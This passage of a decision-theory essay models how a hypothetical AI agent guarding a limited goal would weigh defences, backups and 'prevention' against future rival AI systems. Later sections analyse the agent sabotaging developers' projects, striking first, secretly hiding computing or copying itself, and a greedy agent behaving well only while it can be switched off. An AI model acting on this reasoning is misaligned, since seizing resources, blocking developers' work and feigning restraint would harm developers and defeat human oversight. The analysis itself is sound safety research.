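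For a maxmin agent, only the lowest upper limit matters. If chips limited its rivals to 300, the electricity supply to 90 and the time available to 64, it would plan for 64 and buy 16 units. If it came to doubt its assumption about time, it would plan for 90 and buy about five. So even when the agent combines several limits, its defence depends entirely on the strictest assumption, which may have the weakest support.

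Evidence that makes a rival unlikely, without excluding it, doesn't help this agent. Suppose it learns that the chance of the rival of strength 100 is about 1%, not 50%, but still can't rule out that the rival is certain to come. The expected-utility maximiser raises its defence from 8.3 units to about nine, because the threat it can do something about is now more likely. The maxmin agent still buys no defence. Montiel Olea and colleagues similarly prove that their policy maker keeps the status quo under maxmin regardless of the data. Leonard Savage complained in 1951 that the maxmin rule could make evidence useless in this way. His complaint doesn't apply to a maxmin agent that lowers its upper limit on the strong rival's probability in response to evidence, but such an agent has to decide how far a given amount of evidence should lower that limit.

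### Is choosing a set less arbitrary than choosing a prior?

Choosing an admitted set seems easier than choosing a probability for every rival, since the agent only has to say which rivals are possible. Manski argues that the list of possibilities is "subjective, but it is not an arbitrary construction", because it should come from plausible theory combined with data. A limit such as "nobody can build more than this many chips by next year" is also easier to check than a probability. People can examine the reasoning behind it, and a single counterexample would refute it, whereas no single event can show that a 4% chance should have been 8%.

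But the maxmin agent depends more on the limit than the expected-utility maximiser does on any one probability, so a modest mistake about how strong a rival could be can matter more to the maxmin agent. In the example with c at 0.01, raising the strongest admitted rival from 64 to 100 cuts the maxmin agent's demand from 16 units to none, but cuts the expected-utility maximiser's only from 10 to 8.3. The expected-utility maximiser is sensitive to the strong rival's probability, and its demand falls from 8.3 units to 2.9 if it raises that probability from 50% to 99%.

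Some researchers in AI and philosophy favour simpler hypotheses to make the choice of prior less arbitrary. Manski rejects this, saying that "simplicity" is vague and that he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. If he is right, a preference for simplicity doesn't help the vase agent choose between a prior centred on weak rivals and one centred on strong rivals. It would also be a poor way to narrow the admitted set, since a rival could use methods too complicated for the agent to describe.

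Several dozen groups run climate models, and researchers who compare the models have no good test for which ones to include. They usually take whichever models the groups choose to submit, a practice that one climate scientist called "model democracy". Manski and two colleagues applied minimax regret to a set of such models, treating each as possibly correct so that they didn't have to pick a best one. This is reasonable if the available models cover the important possibilities. For future AI systems, the corresponding set would contain the rivals that somebody had thought of, and there is little reason to expect these to include the most dangerous ones.

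Manski accepts that decision theory assumes the agent can list every possibility and doesn't deal with alternatives that nobody has conceived. A numerical limit on strength partly solves this problem, because it covers any rival below the limit, including ones the agent can't describe. But it works only if strength is a single quantity that determines how well the rival does against the vase's defences. A weak system that had a way round the wall would be more dangerous than its measured strength indicates. A set chosen by judgement is therefore less arbitrary than a prior only where the agent has good reasons for the set's boundary. Without such reasons, the boundary is itself an arbitrary choice, and maxmin makes that choice matter more.

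### How much depends on the formula

Under Tullock's formula, the vase is certain to be lost if the agent spends nothing and the rival has any strength. But a real rival might have no interest in the vase. If it would leave the vase alone nine times in ten, each unit of defence would be worth a tenth as much. For an expected-utility maximiser, this has the same effect as multiplying by ten the utility it loses per unit of resources spent.

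The formula also never lets the agent become completely safe. Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat, which Hirshleifer treats as an extreme case of Tullock's approach, make the larger force certain to win. Suppose the vase is perfectly safe if the agent's defence is at least as strong as the rival, and certain to be lost otherwise. With c at 0.01, the agent matches any known rival weaker than 100 and doesn't resist a stronger one. Its demand rises with the rival's strength to 100 units and then drops to zero, instead of shrinking gradually.

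The gap between the rules also widens. If the rival's strength is equally likely to be 1 or 64, an expected-utility maximiser now buys one unit, because 63 more would cost 0.63 and raise its chance of survival by only 50 percentage points. The maxmin agent buys 64. When c is 0.0001 and the strong rival has strength 100, both agents buy exactly 100.

Even when resources cost nothing, neither agent needs more than 100 units in that last case, so both agents' demand is satiable. The conclusion that both would take everything at zero cost therefore depends on Tullock's assumption that more defence always helps. Under Lanchester's assumption, an expected-utility maximiser would still take everything at zero cost if it thought a rival of any strength might appear, because each further unit would protect it against a few more possible rivals. Under either formula, a maxmin agent acquires nothing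 if the strongest rival it doesn't rule out is stronger than 1/c. If it sets no limit on how strong a rival could be, it acquires nothing at any positive cost.

For conflicts in which there are places to hide and neither side has full information, Hirshleifer prefers a formula based on the difference between the two sides' strengths. Under this formula, a side that spends nothing still has some chance of winning. With the values he gives the keener contestant in one example, including a prize worth 400 units to it, the best response to a known rival is to stay about 66 units ahead until the rival reaches about 307 units, and then to spend nothing. Giving up can therefore be the best response under this formula as well as Tullock's, though how suddenly it happens depends on the formula.

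A different assumption could reverse the discouragement. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) show that under Tullock's formula, more effort by the leader always makes the trailing side's effort less effective. They propose an alternative in which the leader's effort can make the trailing side's effort more effective, as in a patent race with weak patent protection, where competitors can copy the leading firm's discoveries. If the vase agent could likewise learn from a stronger rival's published research or copy its methods, each unit it spent on defence might do more good as the rival improved. Fear of a stronger rival would then give an agent that was already behind a reason to spend more on defence, rather than less as under Tullock's formula.

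## Whether resources limit the damage, lower the odds or prevent the rival

In most of the examples so far, the agent had one kind of defence and only had to decide how much of it to buy. A real agent would also have to choose between walls, decoys, spare copies and stopping people from building the rival. Compared with an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that plans for the worst case will value some of these measures more and others less, even when they cost the same and reduce the risk equally on average.

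Economists distinguish self-insurance, which is spending that reduces the loss if an attack comes, from self-protection, which is spending that reduces the probability of the loss. The terms come from Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). A guardian that moves half of a museum's thousand vases to another city is self-insuring, because a raid on either building can then destroy only 500. Fitting stronger locks or deterring thieves by threatening to retaliate is self-protection. Courbage, Rey and Treich, in *Prevention and precaution*, call both activities prevention. For future AI systems, it is more useful to reserve that word for a third, more drastic measure, which is making sure that nobody builds the rival.

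An agent with a single vase can't self-insure, since half a vase is worth nothing to it. Cook and Graham noted that economists had a theory of insurance and protection for goods with a market price, but not for unique or irreplaceable things. Many limited goals don't depend on a single irreplaceable object. An agent that wants a particular text to survive can store copies in several places. Most people would call this insurance, but if the agent needs only one copy to survive, it is self-protection in Ehrlich and Becker's terms, because each extra copy reduces the chance of losing the text.

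### Averaging over models with a curve

Maxmin and expected utility are extremes, and it helps to have a rule that covers the ground between them. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed one. The agent has several probability models and gives each a weight, μ, for how likely it is to be the right one. It works out an act's expected utility under each model, puts each result through an increasing function φ, and averages:

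V(a) = Σ μ(P) × φ( Σ P(s) × U(a, s) )

The inner sum runs over states of the world and the outer one over models. The agent maximises expected utility if φ is a straight line. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as results improve, a bad result under one model counts for more than an equally large improvement under another, and the agent prefers acts that do about as well whichever model is right. Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

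This smooth rule is attractive partly because it separates what the agent believes from how much it dislikes not knowing. A maxmin agent with a large admitted set might have little information or be very cautious, and the set alone doesn't show which. The economist Larry Epstein challenged the smooth model in 2010 with Ellsberg-style thought experiments. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply to him, argues that the experiments leave this separation intact.

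The weights are a more serious difficulty for an agent worried about unknown rivals. Klibanoff and colleagues describe a manager who hears different probabilities from different experts and has some idea how credible each one is. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the rule a foundation that includes a special case in which the agent believes that data could eventually reveal the true model. The vase agent may meet its decisive rival only once and has no record by which to judge its models. The smooth rule is therefore better suited to an agent that has probabilities but distrusts them than to an agent that has none.

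### Three measures at the same price

Suppose an agent would lose 100 units of value in an attack. It considers two models, one with a 0.2 chance of loss and one with a 0.6 chance, and thinks them equally likely. It is risk-neutral, so only the average loss under each model matters to it. It can buy any of three measures for 5 units:

- A new lock subtracts 0.1 from the chance of loss under both models.
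- A decoy that fools any attacker one time in ten cuts both chances by a tenth, to 0.18 and 0.54.
- A wall removes the danger completely under the 0.2 model and does nothing under the 0.6 model.

The decoy saves 2 units on average if the threat is small and 6 if it is large. An expected-utility maximiser values it at 4 and doesn't buy it. A maxmin agent plans for the large threat, so it values the decoy at 6 and buys it. The wall saves 20 units if the threat is small and none if it is large. The expected-utility maximiser values it at 10 and buys it, while the maxmin agent values it at nothing and doesn't. Both buy the lock, which is worth 10 under either model.

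The table adds two agents that follow the smooth rule with φ(x) = −exp(−λx)/λ, where a larger λ means more ambiguity aversion. It also adds complete prevention, which reduces the chance of loss to zero under both models. Each figure is the most an agent would pay for a measure if that measure were the only one available.

| Measure | Chance of loss afterwards | Expected utility | Smooth rule, λ = 0.02 | Smooth rule, λ = 0.05 | Maxmin |
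|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0.1 or 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Decoy | 0.18 or 0.54 | 4 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Wall | 0 or 0.6 | 10 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Complete prevention | 0 or 0 | 40 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 60 |

The lock and the wall reduce the average chance of loss equally, but the agents disagree only about the wall's value. A pessimistic agent puts more value on a measure that helps more when the threat is worse, and less on one that helps less when the threat is worse.

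Self-insurance usually falls in the same category as the decoy. Moving a tenth of a museum's collection out of reach saves a tenth of the loss whenever an attack succeeds, so it saves more on average when attacks are more likely. For a risk-neutral agent, it is worth exactly as much as the decoy. Backups are similar. Suppose an agent needs at least one copy of its text to survive, survival is worth 1,000 units, each copy costs 20, and each has an independent chance of being destroyed, either 0.2 or 0.6. The expected-utility maximiser keeps five copies and the maxmin agent keeps six. But the maxmin agent stops buying copies if it can't rule out a rival that would find and destroy every one.

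### What the insurance results require

The agent in the table values a unit of resources equally before and after an attack. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2013) drop that assumption in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*. They use the smooth rule and assume that only one state, such as a successful attack, has an ambiguous probability, while the agent knows the relative odds of the other states. They wrote about people and insurance, so applying their results to an AI agent is an analogy.

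Their simplest result is that ambiguity aversion always raises what an agent will pay to exchange a gamble for its average outcome. In the example above, a risk-neutral expected-utility maximiser would pay nothing to exchange the uncertain loss for a certain loss of 40. The agent with λ at 0.05 would pay up to 8.7, and the maxmin agent up to 20. By the same reasoning, ambiguity aversion raises what an agent will pay to remove the danger entirely, because it makes living with the danger look worse and leaves the value of safety unchanged.

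Alary and colleagues find that ambiguity aversion raises demand for self-insurance if the agent's wealth in the ambiguous state is below the certain amount that it would find as good as its prospects in the other states. An ambiguity-averse agent treats this bad state as more likely, so it will pay more to improve it. If its wealth in the ambiguous state is above that amount, demand falls. For instance, an ambiguity-averse agent unsure whether a friendly AI system will turn up would spend less on preparing to benefit from it.

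Self-protection is more complicated. Alary and colleagues prove that ambiguity aversion reduces it when three conditions hold:

- Effort reduces the probability of loss by the same amount under every model, as the lock does, so it leaves the ambiguity unchanged.
- The agent has decreasing absolute risk aversion, meaning that it minds a gamble of a given size less as it becomes richer.
- The loss leaves the agent poor enough that an extra unit of resources is worth more to it then than it is, on average, in the other states.

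To see why, suppose an agent has 100 units of resources, would lose 80 in an attack, and values resources by their logarithm. One more unit is then worth five times as much to it after an attack as before. The agent would give up about 0.62 units to reduce the chance of attack by one percentage point if it puts that chance at 40%, but only about 0.47 if it puts it at 60%. The reduction raises expected utility equally in both cases, but the more pessimistic agent thinks it more likely that it will be left with only 20 units, when it would miss the resources it gave up more.

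This mechanism may have the opposite effect on an agent with a limited goal. Suppose the vase agent uses spare resources only to polish the vase, so they are worthless to it once the vase is gone. Giving up 5 units of polishing to protect the vase then sacrifices 3 units on average if the chance of loss is 40%, but only 2 if it is 60%. A more pessimistic agent therefore expects to sacrifice less for protection. Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, describes a human case with the same structure, in which a client pays a lawyer only if the lawyer wins.

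Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, concluded that ambiguity aversion raises self-protection, the opposite of what Alary and colleagues found. Snow assumes that there are only two states, loss and no loss, and that effort cuts every possible probability of loss by the same proportion, as the decoy does. An expected-utility maximiser adds protection until the last unit is only just worth the resources it uses, on average across the models. That unit lowers the probability of loss by more when the probability is higher, so under the worse model it is worth more than the resources it uses, and a pessimist keeps adding protection.

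These results don't contradict each other. Alary and colleagues point out that effort narrows the gap between the possible probabilities in Snow's model but leaves it unchanged or widens it in theirs. In the example, the decoy narrows the gap from 0.4 to 0.36, the lock leaves it at 0.4, and the wall widens it to 0.6. When effort widens the gap, Alary and colleagues find an even stronger case for less self-protection. They also suggest that the traditional distinction between self-insurance and self-protection may be harder to defend under ambiguity. The table supports this, because whether a measure works best against the worst threats matters more than whether it reduces the loss or its probability.

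The assumption that only one state is ambiguous is restrictive for an agent that can't list its rivals. If two rivals could do different amounts of damage and the agent knew neither probability, these results might not hold. Alary and colleagues acknowledge that their result about insurance cover fails under more general kinds of ambiguity.

### Paying before the danger comes

All these models have a single period, so the agent spends resources on protection and faces the danger at the same time. An AI agent preparing for systems that somebody might build in five years would spend the resources before it faced the danger. Berger (2014) studies this timing in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, with the example of a young person who can exercise now to avoid a heart attack in old age.

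The delay removes the effect that made the pessimist in the logarithmic example choose less protection. The agent uses resources it has today, and fearing a future loss doesn't make those resources more valuable to it. Only the benefit of protection depends on how likely the loss seems. Berger finds that when effort lowers every possible probability of loss by the same amount, a maxmin agent and an expected-utility maximiser choose the same level of self-protection. When effort lowers the probabilities by the same proportion, ambiguity aversion raises self-protection. Under the smooth rule, this requires that the agent's aversion to ambiguity doesn't grow as its prospects improve. If its aversion shrinks as they improve, an agent under that rule also chooses more self-protection when effort lowers every probability by the same amount.

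So for the lock and the decoy, the results for a risk-averse agent match the table when the agent spends its resources in the period before the possible loss. Berger models this timing, and an agent preparing for future rivals faces it too. The finding that ambiguity aversion reduces self-protection comes from the single-period case, so it carries less weight here than its generality might suggest.

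But Berger's model doesn't let the agent save, which might matter. An earlier two-period model by Mario Menegatti, with known probabilities, seemed to show that people who save as a precaution would also protect themselves more. Once Peter let them save and borrow, they set resources aside instead of using them for protection. An AI agent might likewise prefer a reserve it could use against whatever rival appeared, although Peter's result doesn't cover ambiguity.

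Berger also considers it implausible that effort would widen the gap between the possible probabilities. That is reasonable for exercise, which probably helps people at high risk of a heart attack at least as much as people at low risk. It is less reasonable for walls against unknown AI systems, because an agent builds walls against the attacks it understands, and a far more capable rival is the most likely to use other methods. Such walls would mostly remove threats that were already small. If so, worst-case reasoning makes walls less attractive to the agent in all of these models.

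Experiments on people provide little support for any of these predictions. Peter reports that a 1996 study by Carmela Di Mauro and Anna Maffioletti found only weak evidence that ambiguous probabilities changed how people valued self-insurance and self-protection. In a 2021 experiment by Timo Lambregts and colleagues, ambiguity aversion had no effect on the decision. Peter calls the shortage of empirical work the biggest weakness of the literature. The theorems show how an agent would have to behave if it followed the rule, but they are not well-tested descriptions of behaviour.

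### Why a pessimist might choose prevention

A defence has to withstand whatever the rival turns out to be able to do, while preventing the rival from arising works however strong it would have been. This makes prevention much more useful to an agent whose main difficulty is that it can't predict its rivals' abilities.

Prevention also changes the argument from futility. In the earlier example with one stoppable and one unstoppable rival, the maxmin agent bought no protection for a vase worth 1,000 units, while the expected-utility maximiser bought eight units. Suppose both can instead spend resources to ensure that nobody builds either rival. The expected-utility maximiser already has about a 90% chance of keeping the vase, so it would spend up to about 110 units. The maxmin agent treats loss as certain without prevention and survival as certain with it, so it would spend up to 1,000.

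This maxmin agent ignores every chance to build walls, but it would spend nine times as much as the expected-utility maximiser if it saw a way to stop people from building rivals. Its lack of interest in walls therefore doesn't show that it has little interest in resources. Worst-case reasoning can change the kind of security an agent seeks as well as the amount. The government in the info-gap study of defence budgets also changed its mix of forces, but both of its options were armies of its own. A vase agent that moves from walls to prevention starts to control what other people may build, whereas its neighbours might not mind a thick wall or a warehouse full of backups.

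### When prevention might fail

The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that prevention is certain to work. Economists who model self-protection often rule that out. *Self-protection and insurance demand with convex premium principles* (2024), for example, assumes that completely preventing a loss would take infinite effort at infinite cost. Efforts to prevent a future AI system could fail if somebody missed a secret project or a government withdrew from an agreement. Prevention also has to last as long as the goal does. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have only about a 37% chance of lasting the vase's thousand years.

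Suppose the vase agent thinks prevention has between a 30% and a 90% chance of success. The maxmin agent plans for 30% and would spend up to 300 units on it. An expected-utility maximiser that settled on 60% would spend up to about 61. So even fairly unreliable prevention can be worth much more to the maxmin agent. But if the maxmin agent can't rule out that prevention is certain to fail, it spends nothing. It no longer has to justify a limit on how strong a rival could be, but it now has to justify a lower limit on prevention's chance of success.

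The limit on prevention may be easier to justify, because an agent could count chip factories and large data centres, which exist now. But better software could make the count less reassuring, just as it could weaken the limit that computing power sets on a rival's strength.

According to Peter, Eric Briys and colleagues found in 1991 that when protection may not work as intended, it is even harder to say whether more risk-averse people would buy more of it. There is no general reason to expect a simpler answer for ambiguity aversion.

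### When prevention provokes an attack

Prevention is also the measure most likely to make enemies. Few people would attack an agent for storing backups, but developers and governments might well try to shut down one that sabotaged their projects. As with gathering resources, the agent then faces a worst case whether or not it acts.

Suppose the agent considers two models. Under the first, somebody will build a rival with a 50% chance of destroying the vase, and an attempt to prevent this would succeed. Under the second, no rival is coming, but people would respond to the attempt with an attack that had a 30% chance of destroying the vase. The maxmin agent makes the attempt, because it reduces the worst case from 50% to 30%. An expected-utility maximiser that gave the rival a 10% chance of coming would regard the attempt as reckless, because by its estimate the attempt raises the chance of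 losing the vase from 5% to 27%.

If the response had a 60% chance of destroying the vase, the maxmin agent would leave the developers alone, even if all the evidence pointed to the rival, as long as it couldn't rule out the other model. An expected-utility maximiser that was 99% sure of the rival would make the attempt and cut its estimated chance of loss from 49.5% to 0.6%. Because the maxmin agent ignores how likely the two dangers are, it can be much more or much less willing than the expected-utility maximiser to strike first. An agent following Knightian inertia would hold back in both cases unless it had already planned the attempt.

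Prevention by agreement would be less provocative, and a result about insurance suggests when a company might agree in return for very little. *Optimal Insurance under Maxmin Expected Utility* (Birghila, Boonen and Ghossoub, 2020) studies a maxmin customer and an insurer that maximises expected utility. The best contract can include full cover for an event that the customer thinks possible and the insurer thinks impossible, since the insurer never expects to pay. By analogy, a company that was sure it would never build a system able to threaten the vase might promise not to build one in return for very little. The agent would value the promise highly because it took the possibility seriously. But the promise would matter only if the company turned out to be wrong about what it could build, and by then the company might gain far more from breaking the promise than it had received from the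 agent for making it.

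## Whether rivals respond to the agent's defences

The rivals in the contest examples so far had a fixed strength, so the agent could arm without making them stronger. Real rivals might respond to its defences. A company could look at the agent's defences before deciding how powerful a system to build, and that system could look at them before deciding what to do. The agent's arming would then partly determine the threat it faced.

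Tullock's formula, under which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, shows how much this matters. Suppose the vase's survival is worth 100 units of resources to the agent, and the rival would gain W units by getting past the defences. If the agent visibly buys x units first, the rival's best reply is

y = √(xW) − x

or nothing at all if x is at least W. The vase's chance of survival is then √(x/W), or 100% if the rival stays out. The table compares this with a contest in which both sides choose at the same time.

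| Rival's gain from winning | Same time: agent's defence | Same time: rival's effort | Rival replies: agent's defence | Rival replies: rival's effort | Vase's chance (same time / rival replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 4 | 25 | 0 | 80% / 100% |
| 50 | 22 | 11 | 50 | 0 | 67% / 100% |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% / 50% |
| 200 | 22 | 44 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 33% / 25% |
| 400 | 16 | 64 | 6.3 | 43.8 | 20% / 12.5% |

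When a rival has only 50 units to gain, the agent more than doubles its defences to 50 units, which is enough to make the rival stay out. If the rival has 400 units to gain, the agent instead cuts its defences from 16 units to about six, because each further unit would lead the rival to add about three.

The agent's demand for defences can also become satiable if the rival responds to them. Under Tullock's formula, an agent with no other use for its resources never stops adding defences against a rival of fixed strength. Against a rival that responds, it stops at W units, because the rival then no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. This holds only if the rival's possible gain is limited and the rival has other uses for its own resources.

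### The security dilemma

Two sides may arm against each other even if neither wants anything the other has. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, present it as a simple game. Each side either arms or holds back. A normal player gets 1 if both hold back, 0 if both arm, g if it alone arms and −l if it alone holds back. Since g is below 1, it would rather have peace than an advantage. But the other side may be a bad type that always arms. If μ is the probability of that, holding back is worthwhile only if

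μ ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l)

even when a normal opponent would hold back too. With g at 0.5 and l at 1, the cutoff is one third. If being caught unarmed were nine times as bad, it would be about 5%.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky give each player a single probability. Suppose instead that the vase agent can only narrow the chance of a bad rival to between 5% and 40%. An expected-utility maximiser that settled on 20% would hold back under the first set of numbers. A maxmin agent would arm, because it would act as if the chance were 40%.

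The agent's suspicion also affects the developers' choice, because peace in this game requires both sides to trust each other. If developers knew that the agent was harmless but that it expected the worst of them, they would expect it to arm, and would arm themselves.

An agent whose resources have no other use is in an even worse position, because it gives up nothing by arming against a peaceful neighbour. For this agent, g is effectively 1 and the cutoff falls to zero, so it arms if there is any chance of a bad rival, even if it maximises expected utility. Its neighbours then cannot distinguish it from the bad type, although it wants only one vase.

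Such an agent might hold back if others could see what it did and would arm in reply, because it could then never gain an advantage by arming. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version with one side moving first, the first mover's cutoff no longer depends on g. It depends on l and on π, the chance that the other side mistakes restraint for arming:

μ ≤ 1 − l / [(1 + l)(1 − π)]

When l is 1, the agent can tolerate up to a 50% chance of a bad rival if observers always recognise its restraint, 37.5% if they misread it one time in five, and 0% if they misread it half the time. So inspection could restrain an agent that would otherwise arm against everybody, but only if the inspectors were fairly accurate.

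A single mistake can be enough to start a conflict. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that the agent is the bad type, and they mistake restraint for arming 20% of the time. If they then see what looks like arming, Bayes' rule raises the 10% to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%

which is above their cutoff of one third, so they arm against an agent that did nothing.

In a repeated version of the game, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that two normal players eventually reach lasting peace if both know when one of them has misread the other. If a player can't tell how the other side read its actions, the two can fall into permanent conflict, which can remain fairly likely even when mistakes are very rare. Unlike real developers, the players in this model care only about the current round. But the result suggests that developers would be safer telling an AI agent what their monitoring had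 flagged than keeping it secret.

### When a build-up is a reason for fear

A government that sees its neighbour arm may conclude that the neighbour is more aggressive than it thought. Political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) showed that this inference can be reasonable, whereas others had often attributed it to psychological bias. In his model, a state may be greedy or want only security, and it may be trusting or fearful, but its opponent can't be certain of either.

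Suppose developers think an AI agent has a 20% chance of being greedy, a 30% chance of being harmless but fearful, and a 50% chance of being harmless and trusting. If the greedy and fearful kinds would build defences and the trusting kind would not, then seeing the agent build them raises the chance that it is greedy from 20% to 40%. If all three kinds would build them, the chance stays at 20%. Building defences is therefore evidence of greed only if some harmless agents would not have built them.

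A maxmin agent that can't rule out a hostile rival counts as the fearful kind whatever the rival does. If developers know that it plans for the worst, they learn nothing new about its aims from its defences. They may still want to match those defences, because harmless aims are hard to verify and the defences could serve other purposes. When both sides plan for the worst, each arms regardless of what it thinks the other is probably like, so neither gets any reassuring evidence from the other's behaviour. Worst-case readings of intent could therefore keep an arms race going between two sides that only want to be left alone.

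Offensive realists in international relations recommend almost exactly this. They hold that states can never be confident about each other's intentions and must act as if others were hostile. Their critics reply that a rational state can't ignore evidence of good intentions, so it can't keep assuming the worst. That objection applies to an expected-utility maximiser, but a maxmin agent needn't change what it does in response to good behaviour that a hostile rival might have faked, just as it didn't in response to evidence against the rival of strength 100.

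### Restraint as a signal

The critics' best argument comes from a later model of Kydd's, which *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains and tests. Two sides meet twice, and each time they choose whether to cooperate. A benign side gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits a cooperating opponent, −1 if the opponent exploits it and 0 if neither cooperates. A hostile side gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits a cooperating opponent, and its other payoffs are the same. All payoffs in the first meeting are multiplied by a number s, so the stakes can be smaller or larger than in the second. Each side initially thinks the other is benign with probability t.

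Cooperation in the first meeting reveals a benign side if hostile sides wouldn't imitate it:

1. A hostile side that cooperates gives up s in the first meeting. It gains 2t on average in the second, by exploiting an opponent it has fooled. It refuses if s is at least 2t.
2. A benign side that cooperates gives up s(1 − 2t) on average in the first meeting, if t is below one half. It gains 2t in the second, when two benign sides can cooperate safely. It accepts if s is at most 2t/(1 − 2t).

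The second limit is always higher than the first, so some size of gesture works at any level of initial trust above zero. Hostile sides cooperate as well if the stakes are too small, and benign sides don't dare to if the stakes are too large.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the range shrinks as trust falls. When trust (t) is one third, the stakes of the first meeting can be anywhere from 67% to 200% of the later stakes. At 10% trust the range is 20% to 25%, and at 1% it is 2% to 2.04%. A very distrustful pair would have to set the stakes more precisely than seems possible outside a model. A maxmin agent that can't rule out a trust level of zero won't cooperate at any stakes, because in its worst case it is certain to be exploited.

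Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who earned money according to the payoffs. As Kydd's model predicts, pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first stakes were intermediate. Benign players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated at the lowest stakes and almost 85% at the highest. But when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to reach cooperation at intermediate stakes, although the model predicts complete success for some of those stakes. Restraint did convey information, but much less reliably than it could have among perfectly rational players.

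A rival that nobody has built can't take part in the first meeting, so neither side can observe how the other behaves. The people who might build the rival can observe the agent now, but the system they create may not share their trust in the agent. That system might later read about the agent's restraint, but it would have to decide whether the record was honest and whether a greedy agent would have acted any differently. As long as people can easily switch an AI agent off, even a greedy one has good reason to behave well, much as the hostile players cooperate at low stakes.

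In Kydd's 1997 model, weak states, and states for which an arms race or a war would be especially costly, are also the most likely to hold back as a signal. An AI agent that expected to be much weaker than its successors would fit this description. But Kydd also notes that a concession must be risky enough that an aggressive state wouldn't make it, but not too risky. The agent would struggle to design such a concession for future systems whose strength and aims it can't predict. For example, giving up a vault might mean little to one system but allow another to destroy the agent.

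### How far an arms race goes

If two sides do arm, their race may still end. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, models two states that can each add one unit of arms per period and then decide whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender, so a larger m favours defence. Fearon finds an equilibrium in which both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. That happens at the smallest whole number above

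1 / (m − 1)

If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, each side stops building at one unit. If it needs twice the defender's strength, they stop at two units, at 1.1 times they stop at 11, and at 1.01 times they stop at 101. If an attacker needs only to match the defender's strength, they never stop.

Whether the demand for security can be satisfied therefore depends on whether defence has an advantage and on how much either side could build before the other noticed. If a side could secretly add ten units at once, and an attacker needed twice the defender's strength, the same reasoning would put the stopping point at 11 units instead of two. A large secret increase might be more plausible for an AI agent that could copy itself quickly, or hide its computing, than for an army.

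A worst-case planner that doesn't know m has to use the lowest value it can't rule out. If it considers anything from 1.01 to 3 possible, it needs 101 units to feel safe, and a neighbour unsure of its intentions has a reason to build up too. If it can't rule out m = 1, no finite level is enough. Fearon also finds that states may fight at the start if building up to a stable level would be too expensive, so fear of an endless race could lead to an early attack instead.

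Another of Fearon's cases, in which a state that wants only security faces a greedy one, resembles the vase agent more closely. On average the security seeker arms more, because it builds to deter the greedy state, while the greedy state has no reason to build a large army it won't be able to use. So the size of an AI agent's defences would be a poor guide to how much it wanted to take from others.

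The states in Fearon's model know each other's aims and can count each other's weapons, and in most versions they are alike. None of this is true of a rival that exists only as a possibility. The agent can't match such a rival's strength one unit at a time, although it could match the strength of the companies that might build the rival.

### Contests between uncertain contestants

In the contest examples earlier, only the agent planned under ambiguity. Kelsey and Melkonyan study what happens when every contestant is unsure how hard the others will try. Each one has a best guess about the others' effort but gives it a weight of only 1 − δ. The remaining weight, δ, goes to the lowest and highest efforts it considers possible:

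V(x) = (1 − δ) × (value if the guess is right) + δ × [α × (worst case) + (1 − α) × (best case)]

As in the Hurwicz rule, α measures pessimism. In equilibrium, each contestant's best guess is correct and its effort is the best choice given its own doubts. When δ is zero, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no contestant could do better by changing only its own effort.

When two contestants value the prize equally, ambiguity always makes both spend less, whether they are pessimists or optimists. Suppose the prize is worth 100, they consider efforts from 1 to 100 possible, and δ is one half. Each would spend 25 without ambiguity. Complete pessimists spend about 19, because they partly expect to be so far behind that effort is wasted. Complete optimists spend about 15, because they partly expect an easy win.

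With more contestants, optimism can raise effort. In an example from Kelsey and Melkonyan, five contestants compete for a prize worth 10 and believe that efforts can range from 0.5 to 10. Without ambiguity, each makes an effort of 1.6. If δ is one half, contestants who put 30% of the doubtful weight on the worst case make an effort of about 1.7, while those who put 90% on it make an effort of about 1.0. Each contestant normally expects to be well behind the other four combined. An optimist imagines the others making less effort, so the contest looks closer and effort seems more worthwhile. A pessimist imagines them making more, so the contest looks even more hopeless and effort seems less worthwhile.

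Kelsey and Melkonyan find that pessimism always reduces effort once there are enough contestants. By analogy, an AI agent facing several developers would be more likely to hold back out of pessimism than one facing a single equal. Kelsey and Melkonyan also find that if one of two equal contestants becomes more uncertain, both reduce their effort, but the uncertain one reduces it more. An agent that lost confidence in its predictions would therefore make a contest with an equal rival less intense, but it would also give that rival an advantage.

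The pattern changes with the rules for winning. *Ambiguity aversion in the all‐pay auction and war of attrition* (Stong, 2018) studies maxmin contestants who don't know how much the others value the prize. In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins, much as the larger force always wins under Lanchester's equations. Compared with contestants who maximise expected utility, maxmin contestants bid less if they value the prize little and more if they value it highly. In a war of attrition, where contestants keep paying until the others give up, ambiguity aversion can lower everyone's bids.

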